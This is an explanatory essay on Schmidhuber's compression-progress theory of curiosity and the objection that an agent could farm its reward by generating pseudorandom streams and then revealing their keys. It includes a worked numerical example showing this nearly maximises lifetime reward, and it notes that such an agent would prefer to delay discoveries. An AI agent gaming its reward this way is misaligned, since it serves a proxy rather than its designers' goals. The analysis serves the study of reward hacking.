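# Can a Curious Agent Farm Its Reward by Making Its Own Learnable Data?

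## What is an agent paid for compression progress rewarded for?

Compression progress is a measure of learning that can serve as a reward for an artificial agent, a system that receives observations, chooses actions and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, which might gain reward for reaching a goal and lose it for bumping into a wall. An agent rewarded for compression progress gets its reward from its own learning. It keeps a record of everything it has seen and done, and it receives reward whenever it finds a way to write the same record in fewer bits.

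The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on curious agents since 1990 and generalized the idea in a series of papers in the later 2000s. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that this one principle explains the curiosity of infants and physicists and the pleasure people take in music, art and jokes. The reward itself needs only a record, a program that shortens the record, and something that chooses what to do next.

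### The history, the compressor and the controller

The record is the agent's history, stored as raw data. At each time step t, the agent receives an input x(t), performs an action y(t) and receives a reward r(t), and the history up to t is the whole sequence of these triples. Schmidhuber wants the agent to keep all of it, because the agent has no other basis for knowing anything about the world. To show that this is plausible, he gives a rough estimate for people. A human life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, and a brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. If half of those synapses stored 6 bits each, they could hold about 10⁵ bits for every second of life, which is comparable to the data rate of a film at reasonable resolution.

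The compressor is the agent's current program for encoding the history in fewer bits without loss. A predictor can be used to build one. If a program correctly predicts most observations from earlier ones, the agent can store only the program, the observations it got wrong and when they occurred, and still rebuild the full history. If the predictor gives probabilities, the agent can compress the history by assigning short codes to likely events and long codes to unlikely ones.

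Schmidhuber's standard example is gravity. Newton's law fits into a short piece of code, yet it greatly shortens any record of falling apples. To use invented figures, suppose an agent has watched 1,000 falls and recorded 20 positions in each, at 10 bits per position. Stored as a plain list, the record takes 200,000 bits. The agent then learns the law, which takes 500 bits to write down. For each fall it must still store 20 bits for the starting height and moment of release, plus 2 bits per position to correct for measurement error. The total is now 60,500 bits, a saving of 139,500. Einstein's general relativity gave physicists a further saving, because it compactly explains deviations from Newton's law that would otherwise be stored as corrections.

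A description of the data in fewer bits is a better explanation because a program much shorter than the data it reproduces has to use some regularity in the data. A regularity that holds throughout a long record is a good candidate for a law of the environment. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving in bits a discovery.

The controller is the part of the agent that chooses actions to maximise reward. It uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from experience which actions lead to reward later. In the basic scheme, the controller decides where the agent looks and what it tries, which determines what the compressor has to learn from, but it does not shorten the record itself.

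### Counting the saved bits

To turn learning into a number one first needs a cost for a compressor. The simplest is the length cost:

C(p, h) = l(p)

Here h is the history, p is a program that reproduces h, and l(p) is the length of that program in bits. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, spells out that the count must cover both the predictor and the deviations from its predictions. An agent that counted only the deviations could "predict" perfectly by storing the whole history inside the predictor. Under the length cost that trick gains nothing, because the program is then as long as the data. The same accounting applies to a predictor that contains a three-dimensional simulation of the agent's surroundings. Every polygon and texture in the simulation costs bits, and adding one pays only if it removes more bits of correction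 than it adds. (Schmidhuber also gives a time-charged cost, which adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length.)

The reward is the difference between two such costs:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

In the apple example, the agent earns its reward of 139,500 only once. Finding the same law again earns nothing, because the old compressor already contains it.

The reward must compare the old and new compressors on the same history, so that only the compressor differs. Schmidhuber states this condition expressly. If the agent instead compared the old compressor's compressed size for yesterday's record with the new compressor's for today's longer one, it would usually lose reward just by looking around, because new observations add bits. Dividing by the length of the record would not fix this, because an agent could then raise its score without learning anything by walking from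 a noisy street into a quiet cellar, where each observation takes few bits to encode.

The old compressor must therefore handle data that arrived after the agent built it. Schmidhuber's solution is for a program that would stop too early to store the additional data raw. New data that fit no known pattern are thus counted at roughly their full uncompressed length, and if the agent later learns a pattern in them, it is rewarded for the reduction in length.

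Two processes run side by side. The controller acts, observes, checks whether any curiosity reward has arrived and updates itself. Meanwhile, the compressor process evaluates the current compressor on the history so far, runs a learning algorithm to look for a better one, evaluates the result on the same history and sends the controller the difference as reward. Any of these steps may take a long time, so a reward can arrive well after the action that made it possible, which makes it hard for the controller to work out which action that was.

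The controller tries to maximize the sum of all the rewards it expects from now until the end of its life. The agent can add any external reward to its curiosity reward, though Schmidhuber mostly sets the external part to zero to study curiosity alone. He does not discount later rewards, so one great discovery and a long run of small ones are worth the same to the agent if they save the same number of bits in total.

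### The dark room, the noisy screen and the coloured boxes

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes two extreme cases in which an agent gets no reward. In one, the agent's camera always stays in the dark, and in the other, it faces a screen full of white noise. In the dark, the observations never change, so after a brief start the compressor encodes them in almost no space and can hardly do better. The noise has no regularity, so the compressor must store every bit of it, however long it studies the data. In both cases, the encoded length is the same before and after learning, so the reward is zero.

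Simpler rewards fail in one case or the other. An agent rewarded for having a highly compressible history would settle in the dark room, and one rewarded for being wrong would sit in front of the screen. Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, had the second weakness because it rewarded prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever it erred. In 1991 he switched to rewarding the improvement. The dark room is also raised as an objection to the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, who describe agents that act to make their inputs predictable. Schmidhuber points out that his agent has a reason to leave the room, because it learns nothing more there once it can predict it.

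Schmidhuber uses a small world with boxes in two colours to show that such an agent can learn to expect reward in places it has never visited. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and every blue box contains a generator of white noise. When the agent opens a red box, the pattern at first takes many bits to encode. The compressor then finds the rule and needs fewer bits, and the agent's reward is the number of bits saved. The noise in a blue box takes just as many bits, and that number never falls. Once the agent has learned the pattern in a red box, that box gives no more reward than a blue one, so the best policy is to open the next unopened red box. The example depends on someone having filled the red boxes with patterns the agent does not yet know, and on there always being another one to open.

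### Data that looks random and has a short program

The distinction between pattern and noise is less obvious in general than it is with the boxes, but Kolmogorov complexity makes it exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line program can print by repeating "print 1" ten thousand times. For a string of coin tosses, there is typically nothing better than a program that contains the whole string. This can be proved by counting. There are too few short programs for every string to have one, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. With k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

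The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a constant, which matters little for long strings but a great deal for very short ones. For example, 0101010101 has an obvious pattern and 1001011100 does not, but at ten digits a program that prints either one is mostly overhead. The difference in program length becomes meaningful only when the strings run to thousands of digits.

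No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary strings. One can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but in general one cannot tell whether the latest is close to the shortest. Grünwald and Vitányi note that ordinary compression software such as gzip can act as a rough stand-in. An actual agent's compressor also misses some regularities in its data, as any bounded learner (one with limited computing time) can. A learner that only counts how often each digit follows another will detect the pattern in 0101010101 but miss the patterns in many sequences with rules just as short. Schmidhuber suggests, for example, that twelve-tone pieces are less popular than pop songs because most listeners have more trouble detecting their structure, and that listeners who have studied the rules tend to like them better.

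The digits of π are the classic case of a short rule that such a learner misses. They look random, and as far as anyone knows, a learner that guesses the next digit from a window of previous ones will do no better than chance. Schmidhuber states as fact that every finite sequence of digits occurs in π as often as it would in random data, which mathematicians widely believe but have not proved. Yet a short program computes all the digits, so the first n have a complexity of only about log n bits plus a constant.

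Data that look complex can have a very short description. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the firms StorageReview and Micron computed 314 trillion digits of π by running one server continuously for nearly 110 days. Those digits take about 10¹⁵ bits to write out in binary, but a program of fixed size plus 49 bits to say where to stop is enough to specify them. The program's length does not reflect the 110 days of computation.

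Any determined learner could in principle find the rule for π, because the rule is public and contains no secret. A pseudorandom generator is a short deterministic program that stretches a short secret string, the seed or key, into a long sequence that looks random. More precisely, no algorithm whose running time stays within a fixed power of the seed's length can distinguish the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, or guess the next bit appreciably better than chance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how JAX, a numerical computing library, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the encryption key. Anyone who has the seed can recompute the entire sequence with little computation.

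Suppose a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most the length of the seed plus the length of the generator, a few thousand bits altogether. A bounded learner without the seed must store all million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for a learner with the stated limit on running time, the output has almost as much randomness as coin tosses of the same length and almost no structure to learn. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers conjecture but nobody has proved.

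So the same string can be noise or pattern depending on who reads it and what they know. Without the seed, the million bits look like noise. A learner that receives the seed can compress them to a few thousand bits. The encrypt-and-reveal scheme, which stores the stream first and discloses the key afterwards, relies on this drop.

### Two ways to earn

Schmidhuber writes that there are "at least two ways of having fun". The agent can run a learning algorithm to better compress the data it already has, or it can act to generate more data and then learn to compress that.

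The definition of the reward limits how much an agent can earn from a fixed history. While the history stays the same, the rewards for successive improvements add up to its compressed length under the first compressor minus its compressed length under the latest one. The latter can never fall below the Kolmogorov complexity of the history (strictly, a close variant of it). The total reward is therefore capped, however cleverly the agent studies the history, and an agent near the cap has to get new data to earn much more.

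New data raise the limit on reward only if the current compressor needs more bits to encode them than their shortest description contains. Coin tosses don't meet this condition, and neither do observations from another hour in the dark. Data that look random at first but follow a short rule can earn the most reward, provided the learner can find that rule or acquires it some other way.

Schmidhuber argues that rewarding compression progress is useful because short explanations of the past usually reflect some repeating regularity, which also helps to predict the future. External rewards are rare in realistic settings, so an agent that waits for them learns slowly. An agent that uses the time to learn how its world works can later combine what it has learned to reach goals. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, since one can always design environments in which seeking regularities makes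 the agent perform worse, and he relies on the real world being "benign enough". He cites several of his own experiments from 1991 to 2002 in which curiosity reward sped up the collection of external reward. These results are encouraging, but by his own description the systems had only a few hours of experience in limited artificial worlds.

The premise is about regularities in the environment, but the reward formula contains a history and two compressors, with no term for where the history came from. Schmidhuber expects the reward for learning to fade in environments where nothing new remains to be learned after some time, so that external goals take over. That holds if all learnable data comes from the environment. An agent with some memory and the ability to run programs can also generate data itself, and critics of the theory ask what it will do once it uses the second way of earning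 reward on that data.

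## How could the agent manufacture its own reward?

Schmidhuber describes curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" regular data whose regularity the agent does not yet know, and he counts painters, musicians and pure mathematicians among the creators. His critics worry that an agent would create data that is much easier to make than paintings or theorems. In 2009 Steve Rayhawk and Eliezer Yudkowsky each described a version of the same trick, in which the agent uses a short key to generate a long, random-looking stream, records the stream, and only then looks at the key.

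### A long sequence from a short seed

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010), a two-page paper, describes Rayhawk's version and credits it to a personal communication from Rayhawk the year before. The agent starts with a random seed of n bits that is "unknown but accessible", meaning that the agent has not seen it but can look it up. A pseudorandom generator expands the seed into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, which the agent records. Because the generator is good and the agent is a bounded learner, the agent finds no pattern and needs roughly 2ⁿ bits to store the sequence. Once it looks up the seed, it can replace the sequence with the seed and the generator's code, which has a fixed length. This shrinks the record from about 2ⁿ bits to about n, and increasing n can make the saving arbitrarily large.

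The exponential length is a weak point, because each bit added to the seed doubles both the length of the sequence and the number of possible seeds. Looks estimates that, for an n-bit seed, testing every seed against the opening of the sequence takes on the order of n·2ⁿ steps. Writing the sequence down takes 2ⁿ steps, so an agent that can record it has nearly enough computing time to find the seed without looking it up. With a 20-bit seed, the sequence is about a million bits long, and an ordinary computer can try all the seeds in seconds. With a 256-bit seed, nobody could try all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possibilities, but nobody could store 10⁷⁷ bits either.

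The scheme works even if the sequence is not exponentially long. If a 256-bit seed produces only a million bits, the agent can easily store the sequence but cannot realistically guess the seed. Looks remarks that most people would find such progress very uninteresting, and examines how much of it remains when running time is taken into account.

### Encrypt and reveal

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put his version of the objection to Schmidhuber in the question session of Schmidhuber's talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in October 2009. The fullest published account is Yudkowsky's own, in *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a Stanford University lecture on what goals people should give to very capable machines. He used the exchange to illustrate a goal whose highest-scoring outcome the designer had not foreseen.

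In MIRI's edited transcript *AI Alignment*, Schmidhuber proposes a single goal for artificial intelligence, increasing the compression of environmental data. He argues that science and art both do this. Yudkowsky agrees about science and describes a device that would score higher. It encrypts streams of 1s and 0s with a cryptographic key and then reveals the key, so that a long stream that looked random turns out to be all 1s.

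Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a key. Without the key, the result looks like a million coin tosses. Once the agent has the key, it can decrypt the stream and see the 1s. The compressor must still preserve the encrypted stream exactly, but a short program containing the cipher, the key and an instruction to encrypt a million 1s can now reproduce it. In terms of bits, this is the same as Rayhawk's example. Encrypting a trivial input is a standard way to build a pseudorandom generator, and the JAX library does this.

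Yudkowsky argued that designers who propose a goal tend to imagine outcomes they would like, such as science and art, and their brains throw out the ones that seem ridiculous. A machine that searches a wider range of actions has no reason to throw those out.

The objection applies fully to an agent whose only goal is compression progress, but it is unclear whether Schmidhuber recommended such an agent at the summit. The New Atlantis (2009), which live-blogged the event, reported that his talk was about how human intelligence, art and humour work. In his papers, he says that many systems have goals beyond satisfying their curiosity. Simply adding external reward to the curiosity reward does not remove the problem. If the agent gets 100 for reaching a goal and several hundred thousand from a revealed key, the goal will hardly affect what it does. The designer would have to scale down the curiosity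 reward, which would also shrink the reward for real discoveries.

If Schmidhuber answered, none of these written accounts includes his reply. MIRI's transcript moves on after the question, and the live blog describes the talk but leaves out the question session. *Singularity Summit 2009*, Khan's report for *Discover* magazine, praises the talk but does not mention the exchange. Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for helpful discussion, so Schmidhuber probably knew of the objection by 2010, but the paper contains no reply from him. A reply may survive on video, since The New Atlantis noted in November 2009 that a recording of his talk was online.

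### Being told the key, finding it, or learning a rule

Another version, from an online forum, has no reveal. One player picks a key for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, with the first k bits random and the rest zero, and uses it to generate a few terabytes of data. The second player searches for the key by trying the possibilities, and once he finds it, he can compress the terabytes to kilobytes. The first player then picks a new key for the same cipher, and the game can go on forever. The author offered it as a counterexample to Schmidhuber's theory of beauty, in which an observer takes pleasure in compressing what had seemed incompressible.

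The difficulty depends on k, the number of random bits. With 30 random bits there are about a billion keys, and each further bit doubles the number. If a computer takes one minute to search all the keys with 30 random bits, it would take about 2,000 years with 60. A player who wants steady rewards would therefore choose a k that makes the search just short enough to finish.

An agent saves the same number of bits whether it searches for a key or is told it, but if it is told, it only has to recognise what the key is for. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe three possibilities for a new object. It may be pure noise relative to what the learner has stored. It may contain a pattern of its own, which the learner can compress without reference to anything else. Or it may allow a shorter description of the older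 data, which they call being interesting in context. A disclosed key is an extreme example of the third. Taken alone, it is 256 random bits without any pattern, but combined with the stored stream it saves almost a million bits.

The search version fits Herrmann and Schmidhuber's account less well. They treat learning as a trade-off between effort and length, studying how the length of the shortest program that outputs the data within r steps drops as r grows. For an encrypted stream, the program containing the cipher and key is short and runs quickly, so the drop comes almost immediately. Finding that program takes much longer, but their measure leaves out the search. They assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to the shortest description available at each level of effort. That may be reasonable for many kinds of data, but ciphers are designed to keep a learner without the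 key far from that description.

A third possibility, which involves no secret, is that the agent makes data, such as a number puzzle or a drawing with a hidden construction, from a simple rule and then learns the rule from the data. This is closest to what Schmidhuber has in mind when he writes about art. He illustrates his theory with two of his own drawings, one of a face and one of a butterfly and a vase of flowers, both following simple geometric rules. He reports that he found the rules only after hundreds of failed attempts and that finding them was extremely rewarding.

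Rules of this kind yield little reward once the compressor has learned to exploit them. Suppose the agent draws 20 random bits and repeats them 50,000 times to make a million-bit stream. A compressor that cannot yet detect repetition stores the stream in full, then learns to detect repeated blocks and saves nearly all of it. Next the agent repeats a different block of 20 bits. The improved compressor detects the repetition after two or three copies, so it needs perhaps 60 bits for the new stream from the start, and further learning can save almost nothing. The agent has to come up with a new kind of rule each time, as an artist or a mathematician does. A cipher avoids this problem because knowing how it works does not help to compress a stream made with an unknown key.

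### One case in numbers

Suppose each stream has 1,000,000 bits, each key has 256 bits, and the code for the generator takes 5,000 bits. When the first stream arrives, the compressor finds no pattern and stores it raw. Then the device discloses the key, and the compressor replaces the stream with the generator and the key, which together take 5,256 bits. Counting only the stream, the agent's reward is the 994,744 bits saved.

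In the second round the device uses a fresh key. The compressor already contains the generator but cannot use it until the key arrives, so it again stores a million bits raw. After the disclosure it needs only another 256 bits, and the reward is 999,744. Every later round gives the same reward.

| Round | Record before the key (bits) | Record after the key (bits) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5,256 | 994,744 |
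| 2 | 1,005,256 | 5,512 | 999,744 |
| 3 | 1,005,512 | 5,768 | 999,744 |
| 100 | 1,030,344 | 30,600 | 999,744 |

After 100 rounds the agent has earned 99,969,400 bits of reward, and its compressed record of the 100 million observed bits takes up 30,600 bits. Counting the disclosed keys as observations would change little. Each key would take up 256 bits in the record both before and after the compressor uses it, and the saving per round would rise to the full million bits.

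Both copies of the compressor work on the same history, as Schmidhuber requires, and the compression is lossless. The agent has not tampered with the calculation of its reward. It does learn the key to each round's stream, but that key is useless for predicting anything else.

At the data rate Schmidhuber estimates for a human brain, about 10⁵ bits per second, each stream would take ten seconds to observe.

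### The most an agent can earn in a lifetime

How good is this compared with everything else the agent could do? There is a ceiling on the total reward, and it follows from the definition in a few lines. (This is an original derivation from Schmidhuber's definition, not a result quoted from his papers.)

Number the compressor's improvements 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. Let L₀ be the compressed size of the history at the start, and let Lₖ be its compressed size just after improvement k. Between two improvements new data arrive, and the compressor then in use has to encode them. Let Aₖ be the number of bits it spends on the data that arrive before improvement k. Just before the improvement, the record has size Lₖ₋₁ + Aₖ. Just after it, the record has size Lₖ. The reward is the difference:

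rₖ = Lₖ₋₁ + Aₖ − Lₖ

Adding up the rewards, each intermediate size appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel except the first and the last:

r₁ + … + rₙ = L₀ + (A₁ + … + Aₙ) − Lₙ

The total reward over a life thus equals the starting size, plus the bits that successive compressors used to encode data as it arrived, minus the final compressed size. The agent's path between the starting and final sizes does not otherwise affect the total.

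The final size is always more than zero, and a sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit for each bit that arrives, because it can always store the data raw. So if the starting record is negligible, the agent can earn at most about one bit of reward for every raw bit it observes. On Schmidhuber's figures for a human life, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. An agent whose compressor can't store data raw could exceed this limit. If the compressor confidently predicts a 0 and sees a 1, a probabilistic code may need several bits to record the mistake, and the agent could collect extra reward by provoking such mistakes and then correcting them.

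To reach the limit, a stream of data must fill the agent's senses, look random as it arrives, and later compress to almost nothing. The dark room fails because its data is compressible from the start, and white noise fails because it never becomes compressible. Encrypt and reveal comes very close to the ideal. In the example above, the agent collects 99.97 per cent of the limit over 100 rounds, and the shortfall is the length of the keys and one copy of the generator. No other way of using the same observations could yield even 0.04 per cent more reward.

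Longer streams bring the agent closer still. Since Schmidhuber does not discount later rewards, a device could run a single stream for the agent's whole life and reveal the key at the end. Many short rounds give nearly the same total reward with much less waiting, but each round loses 256 bits.

### Why ordinary science earns less

In the invented example of falling apples, a real discovery behaves differently. Learning the law of gravity from 1,000 falls cut the agent's record from 200,000 bits to 60,500, so the reward was 139,500, about 70 per cent of the maximum for those observations.

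The agent then watches another 1,000 falls. Its compressor already contains the law, so the new observations take 60,000 bits both when they arrive and afterwards, and the reward is zero. After 100,000 falls, the raw data amount to 20 million bits, but the total reward is still 139,500, or 0.7 per cent of the ceiling. A better theory might reduce the corrections a little further, as Einstein's did with Newton's, but most of the data would already be compressed on arrival.

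In science, then, success reduces later reward. A law is valuable because it applies to observations the agent has not made yet, and for the same reason those observations give no reward. To get more, the agent has to move to a part of the world where its present laws fail and find a new law there. With encrypted streams, learning one key doesn't help with the next, so each new stream offers the full reward however much the agent has learned.

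The formula can also give a larger reward for a later discovery. Suppose the agent does not work out the law of gravity until it has seen all 100,000 falls. It stores 20 million bits raw and then reduces them to 6,000,500, for a reward of 13,999,500. That is about a hundred times what it earned by learning the law early, although it now knows the same things and has known them for less time. An agent that maximises its lifetime total would therefore prefer to make its discoveries late. In Schmidhuber's design the controller does not run the compressor's learning, so it may have no way to postpone a discovery about apples, except perhaps by avoiding the observations that would reveal the law. A device that withholds the key until the stream is complete would delay the discovery for it.

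In defense of the theory, nature also contains long records that look like noise until somebody finds the rule, and a few such discoveries might yield as much reward as many rounds with a cipher. But such records are hard to find, the agent cannot know beforehand that a short rule exists, and it may spend its whole life on data that really are noise. The device, by contrast, is built with a short rule and reveals it on schedule.

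### What the scheme needs

Encrypt and reveal works only if several assumptions about the agent and its reward are true, and most replies to the critics involve denying at least one of them.

- The history must hold the whole stream until the key arrives. Schmidhuber tells designers to store all raw data, which suits the scheme, whereas an agent that forgot old observations after a few seconds would have nothing left to compress.
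- The compressor must be a bounded learner. One with unlimited computing time could find the key from the first few hundred bits, and the rest of the stream would then arrive at almost no cost.
- It must nevertheless be able to use a key once it has one. The method that improves the compressor has to connect a 256-bit string with a stream recorded earlier and put both into one short program. A neural network that only learns to guess the next digit from the preceding ones would probably never do so, and Schmidhuber himself notes that finding this kind of regularity takes a more general search over programs.
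- The agent must count running time cheaply or not at all when it prices a compressor. If running the cipher costs about as much as storing its output, there is no saving.
- The keys must be unpredictable. If the agent could work out the next key from earlier ones, it would know the next stream in advance.
- The controller has to discover the scheme and come to expect reward from it. Short rounds help here, because the reward follows soon after the actions that led to it. The rule of thumb that Herrmann and Schmidhuber derive would also help. They show that, under two general assumptions about how data arise, the chance of further progress on an object falls exponentially with the length of time since the last progress, and they conclude that the most promising object is usually the one that gave progress most recently. Their proofs concern the compression of a single string. An agent that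 applied the rule to sources of data would keep going back to a machine that had paid out a moment ago.
- The reward must be indifferent to where data come from and to what kind of pattern they contain. Schmidhuber's formula is, since it compares only two compressors on one history.
- The key must be absent from the agent's history while the stream arrives. Rayhawk's seed is unknown to the agent until it looks, Yudkowsky's device keeps the key to itself for a time, and in the forum game the other player has it. An agent that chose the seed and ran the generator in its own memory could have recorded the seed before the first bit of the stream appeared, and a compressor with access to that record could encode the whole stream in a few thousand bits straight away.

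## Is there anything to learn from a computation one ran oneself?

An agent that writes a generator, picks a seed and runs the program has determined every bit of its output. One could argue that the agent therefore has nothing to learn from that output, and in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity there is a short proof of this.

### Why the output adds almost nothing

Let G be a program, s its seed, and x the first n bits that G produces from s. If G and s are shorter than the output, then

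K(x) ≤ l(G) + l(s) + O(log n)

Here K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and O(log n) is a term that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log n.

To prove this, it is enough to write one program that prints x, because the shortest such program cannot be longer. The program begins with instructions to read a program, a seed and a number, run the program on the seed, and stop after printing that many bits. G, s and n follow. The instructions have a fixed length, n takes about log n bits, and a few more logarithmic terms mark where G and s end.

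In the running example, the generator takes 5,000 bits, the seed takes 256, and the stream's length, one million bits, takes 20 bits to write. If the stream were a trillion bits long, its length would take 40 bits to write, so a million times more output would add 20 bits to the description.

An agent whose history already contains the generator and the seed needs even fewer bits, because it can point to them. Stating a position in a history of 10¹² bits takes 40 bits, so marking where the generator and the seed begin and end takes 160. With another 20 bits for the length, a million-bit stream adds about 200 bits to the complexity of the history.

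The same reasoning covers any amount of computation done without input. The starting state of a deterministic machine and the number of steps it has run then determine everything in its memory. Schmidhuber's example of limited computing power is a machine that performs 10 trillion operations per second. In a century without input, it would perform about 3 × 10²² operations, a number that takes 75 bits to write. All that computation would therefore add about 75 bits, plus a constant, to the complexity of its memory.

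### Levin's uninformed witness

A related result concerns what the output is about. In 1984 the computer scientist Leonid Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, studied the information that one string contains about another:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The algorithmic mutual information I(x : y) is the number of bits one saves by describing x and y together instead of separately. Levin proved that, for any computable function f, I(f(x) : y) exceeds I(x : y) by at most a constant that does not depend on x or y. He compares processing x to an interrogation: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" If an agent picks a seed without reference to the planets, it cannot learn anything about the planets by expanding that seed.

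*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Levin with first observing that the rule that processing data cannot increase its information about something else, already familiar for probabilities, also holds for individual strings. The usual proof does not carry over, and the rule holds only up to a small tolerance, partly because the program doing the processing can itself contain information. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) gives a version for infinite sequences in which the program's complexity appears as a separate term. An agent that runs a program containing a star catalogue may learn about stars, but no more than the catalogue contained.

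Adding random numbers hardly helps. Levin also bounded the average gain from random processing, which implies that the probability of gaining m bits of information about y is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵐ. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million times the constant. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) presents the same law and comments that blind guessing does not seem to be a good policy.

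### A description that exists but that the agent has not found

These results concern which descriptions exist, not how long it takes to find one, and Levin remarks that he mostly ignores the speed of computation. But compression progress depends on finding shorter descriptions. An agent that always had the shortest description would earn almost no reward from its own computations, but it would earn almost none from falling apples either, because it would never have a longer description to improve on.

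The bound shows that apples can add much more to the complexity of the history than a self-made stream can. But Schmidhuber's reward does not measure that difference, and a bounded learner can be far from finding the shortest description of data it made itself.

Finzi and colleagues begin their paper with this conflict. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games such as chess by playing against itself. It used no human games, and both the rules and the learning method have short descriptions. Yet the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. By the bound above, the network contains little more information than the rules, the method and the random numbers used in training. Finzi and colleagues think it would clearly be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. For an observer who cannot repeat thousands of hours of training,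 having the rules and the method is very different from having the trained network.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's computing time into account. It starts from a time limit T and considers every program P that can, within that limit, assign a probability to any possible version of the data X and draw samples from the same distribution. The best program P\* is the one that minimises

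|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term, the length of the program P\*, is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure that this observer can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. It measures what still looks random to the observer. Together they form a two-part description, in which the program describes the regularity and the remaining bits single out the particular data.

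The best model of n coin tosses is a very short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n. If the data are either 0101… or 1010… with equal probability, both quantities are small.

These definitions give exact form to the earlier statement that pseudorandom output looks like coin tosses to a bounded learner. If a generator G stretches a random k-bit seed to n bits, observers limited to polynomial time face

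n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c
epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage a fast algorithm has in telling the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues also prove that running the generator raises the time-bounded entropy by at least n − k, minus a constant and the nε term. In ordinary information theory, a deterministic program can never do this.

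With a million-bit stream and a 256-bit seed, n − k is 999,744, which is also the reward per round, from the second round on, in the encrypt-and-reveal example. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so the match at a single key size is only an illustration. The agent's device creates apparent randomness, the key then removes it, and the agent is rewarded for the removal, although the epiplexity of the stream stays close to constant throughout.

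The reward also depends on the order of events. In classical information theory, two items contain the same total information whichever comes first. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for computationally bounded observers. They take a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute and hard to undo, and show that the total is larger when the observer predicts the scrambled string first and the original second. In encrypt and reveal, nearly all of the reward is likewise the difference between how much information the stream contains for the agent when it comes before the key and how much it contains when it comes after.

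### Three automata, eight bits each

Computation can also produce data that are neither noise nor trivial. Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from only its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

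The researchers applied a cellular automaton rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks of the kind used for language to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, which is periodic and easy to reverse, the networks learned the task quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and estimated epiplexity was high.

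The three generating programs differ only in the rule number, so their lengths differ by a few bits at most. Yet one produced a trivial exercise, one produced noise, and one produced data a network could keep learning from for a long time. An agent that makes its own data can therefore make data with real structure without needing a longer program, but it cannot tell from a program's length which kind of data it will get.

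In another experiment, a network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. When h cells were hidden, its remaining uncertainty settled at h bits, and the computing power needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with the network having learned to try all 2ʰ possibilities and rule out those that contradicted the cells it had already seen. The program that generated the data contains no such procedure. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much longer an observer's best model can be than the program that generated the data. They prove only the much weaker claim that, if one-way functions exist, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The proof does not construct an example.

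For rule 54, they also compared networks that had to give the final row directly with networks that could work through the intermediate rows. At low computing power, the direct networks did better and built up more and more complex models. Past a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself and ran it. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual because natural data rarely have a short generating program that a learner has enough computing power to run. Self-made data normally do have such a program.

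These results rely on estimates of epiplexity, because nobody can search all programs. One of the researchers' two methods takes the bits the network needed to encode each training item when it first arrived, subtracts the bits the final network would need, and sums the differences. The sum is close to a running total of compression progress that leaves out the bits needed to describe the model. The researchers describe this method as a heuristic, and their more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller. An agent rewarded by the heuristic would be vulnerable to encrypt and reveal. If its network could use the key, revealing it would reduce the bits needed for the whole stream at once, and the estimate would rise by about a million bits, although the epiplexity as defined would hardly change.

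### The agent's own record of its actions

So far, the bounded learner has been ignorant because nobody gave it the short description. But if the agent typed in the generator's code and chose the seed, its history, which includes its actions, contained the description from the start.

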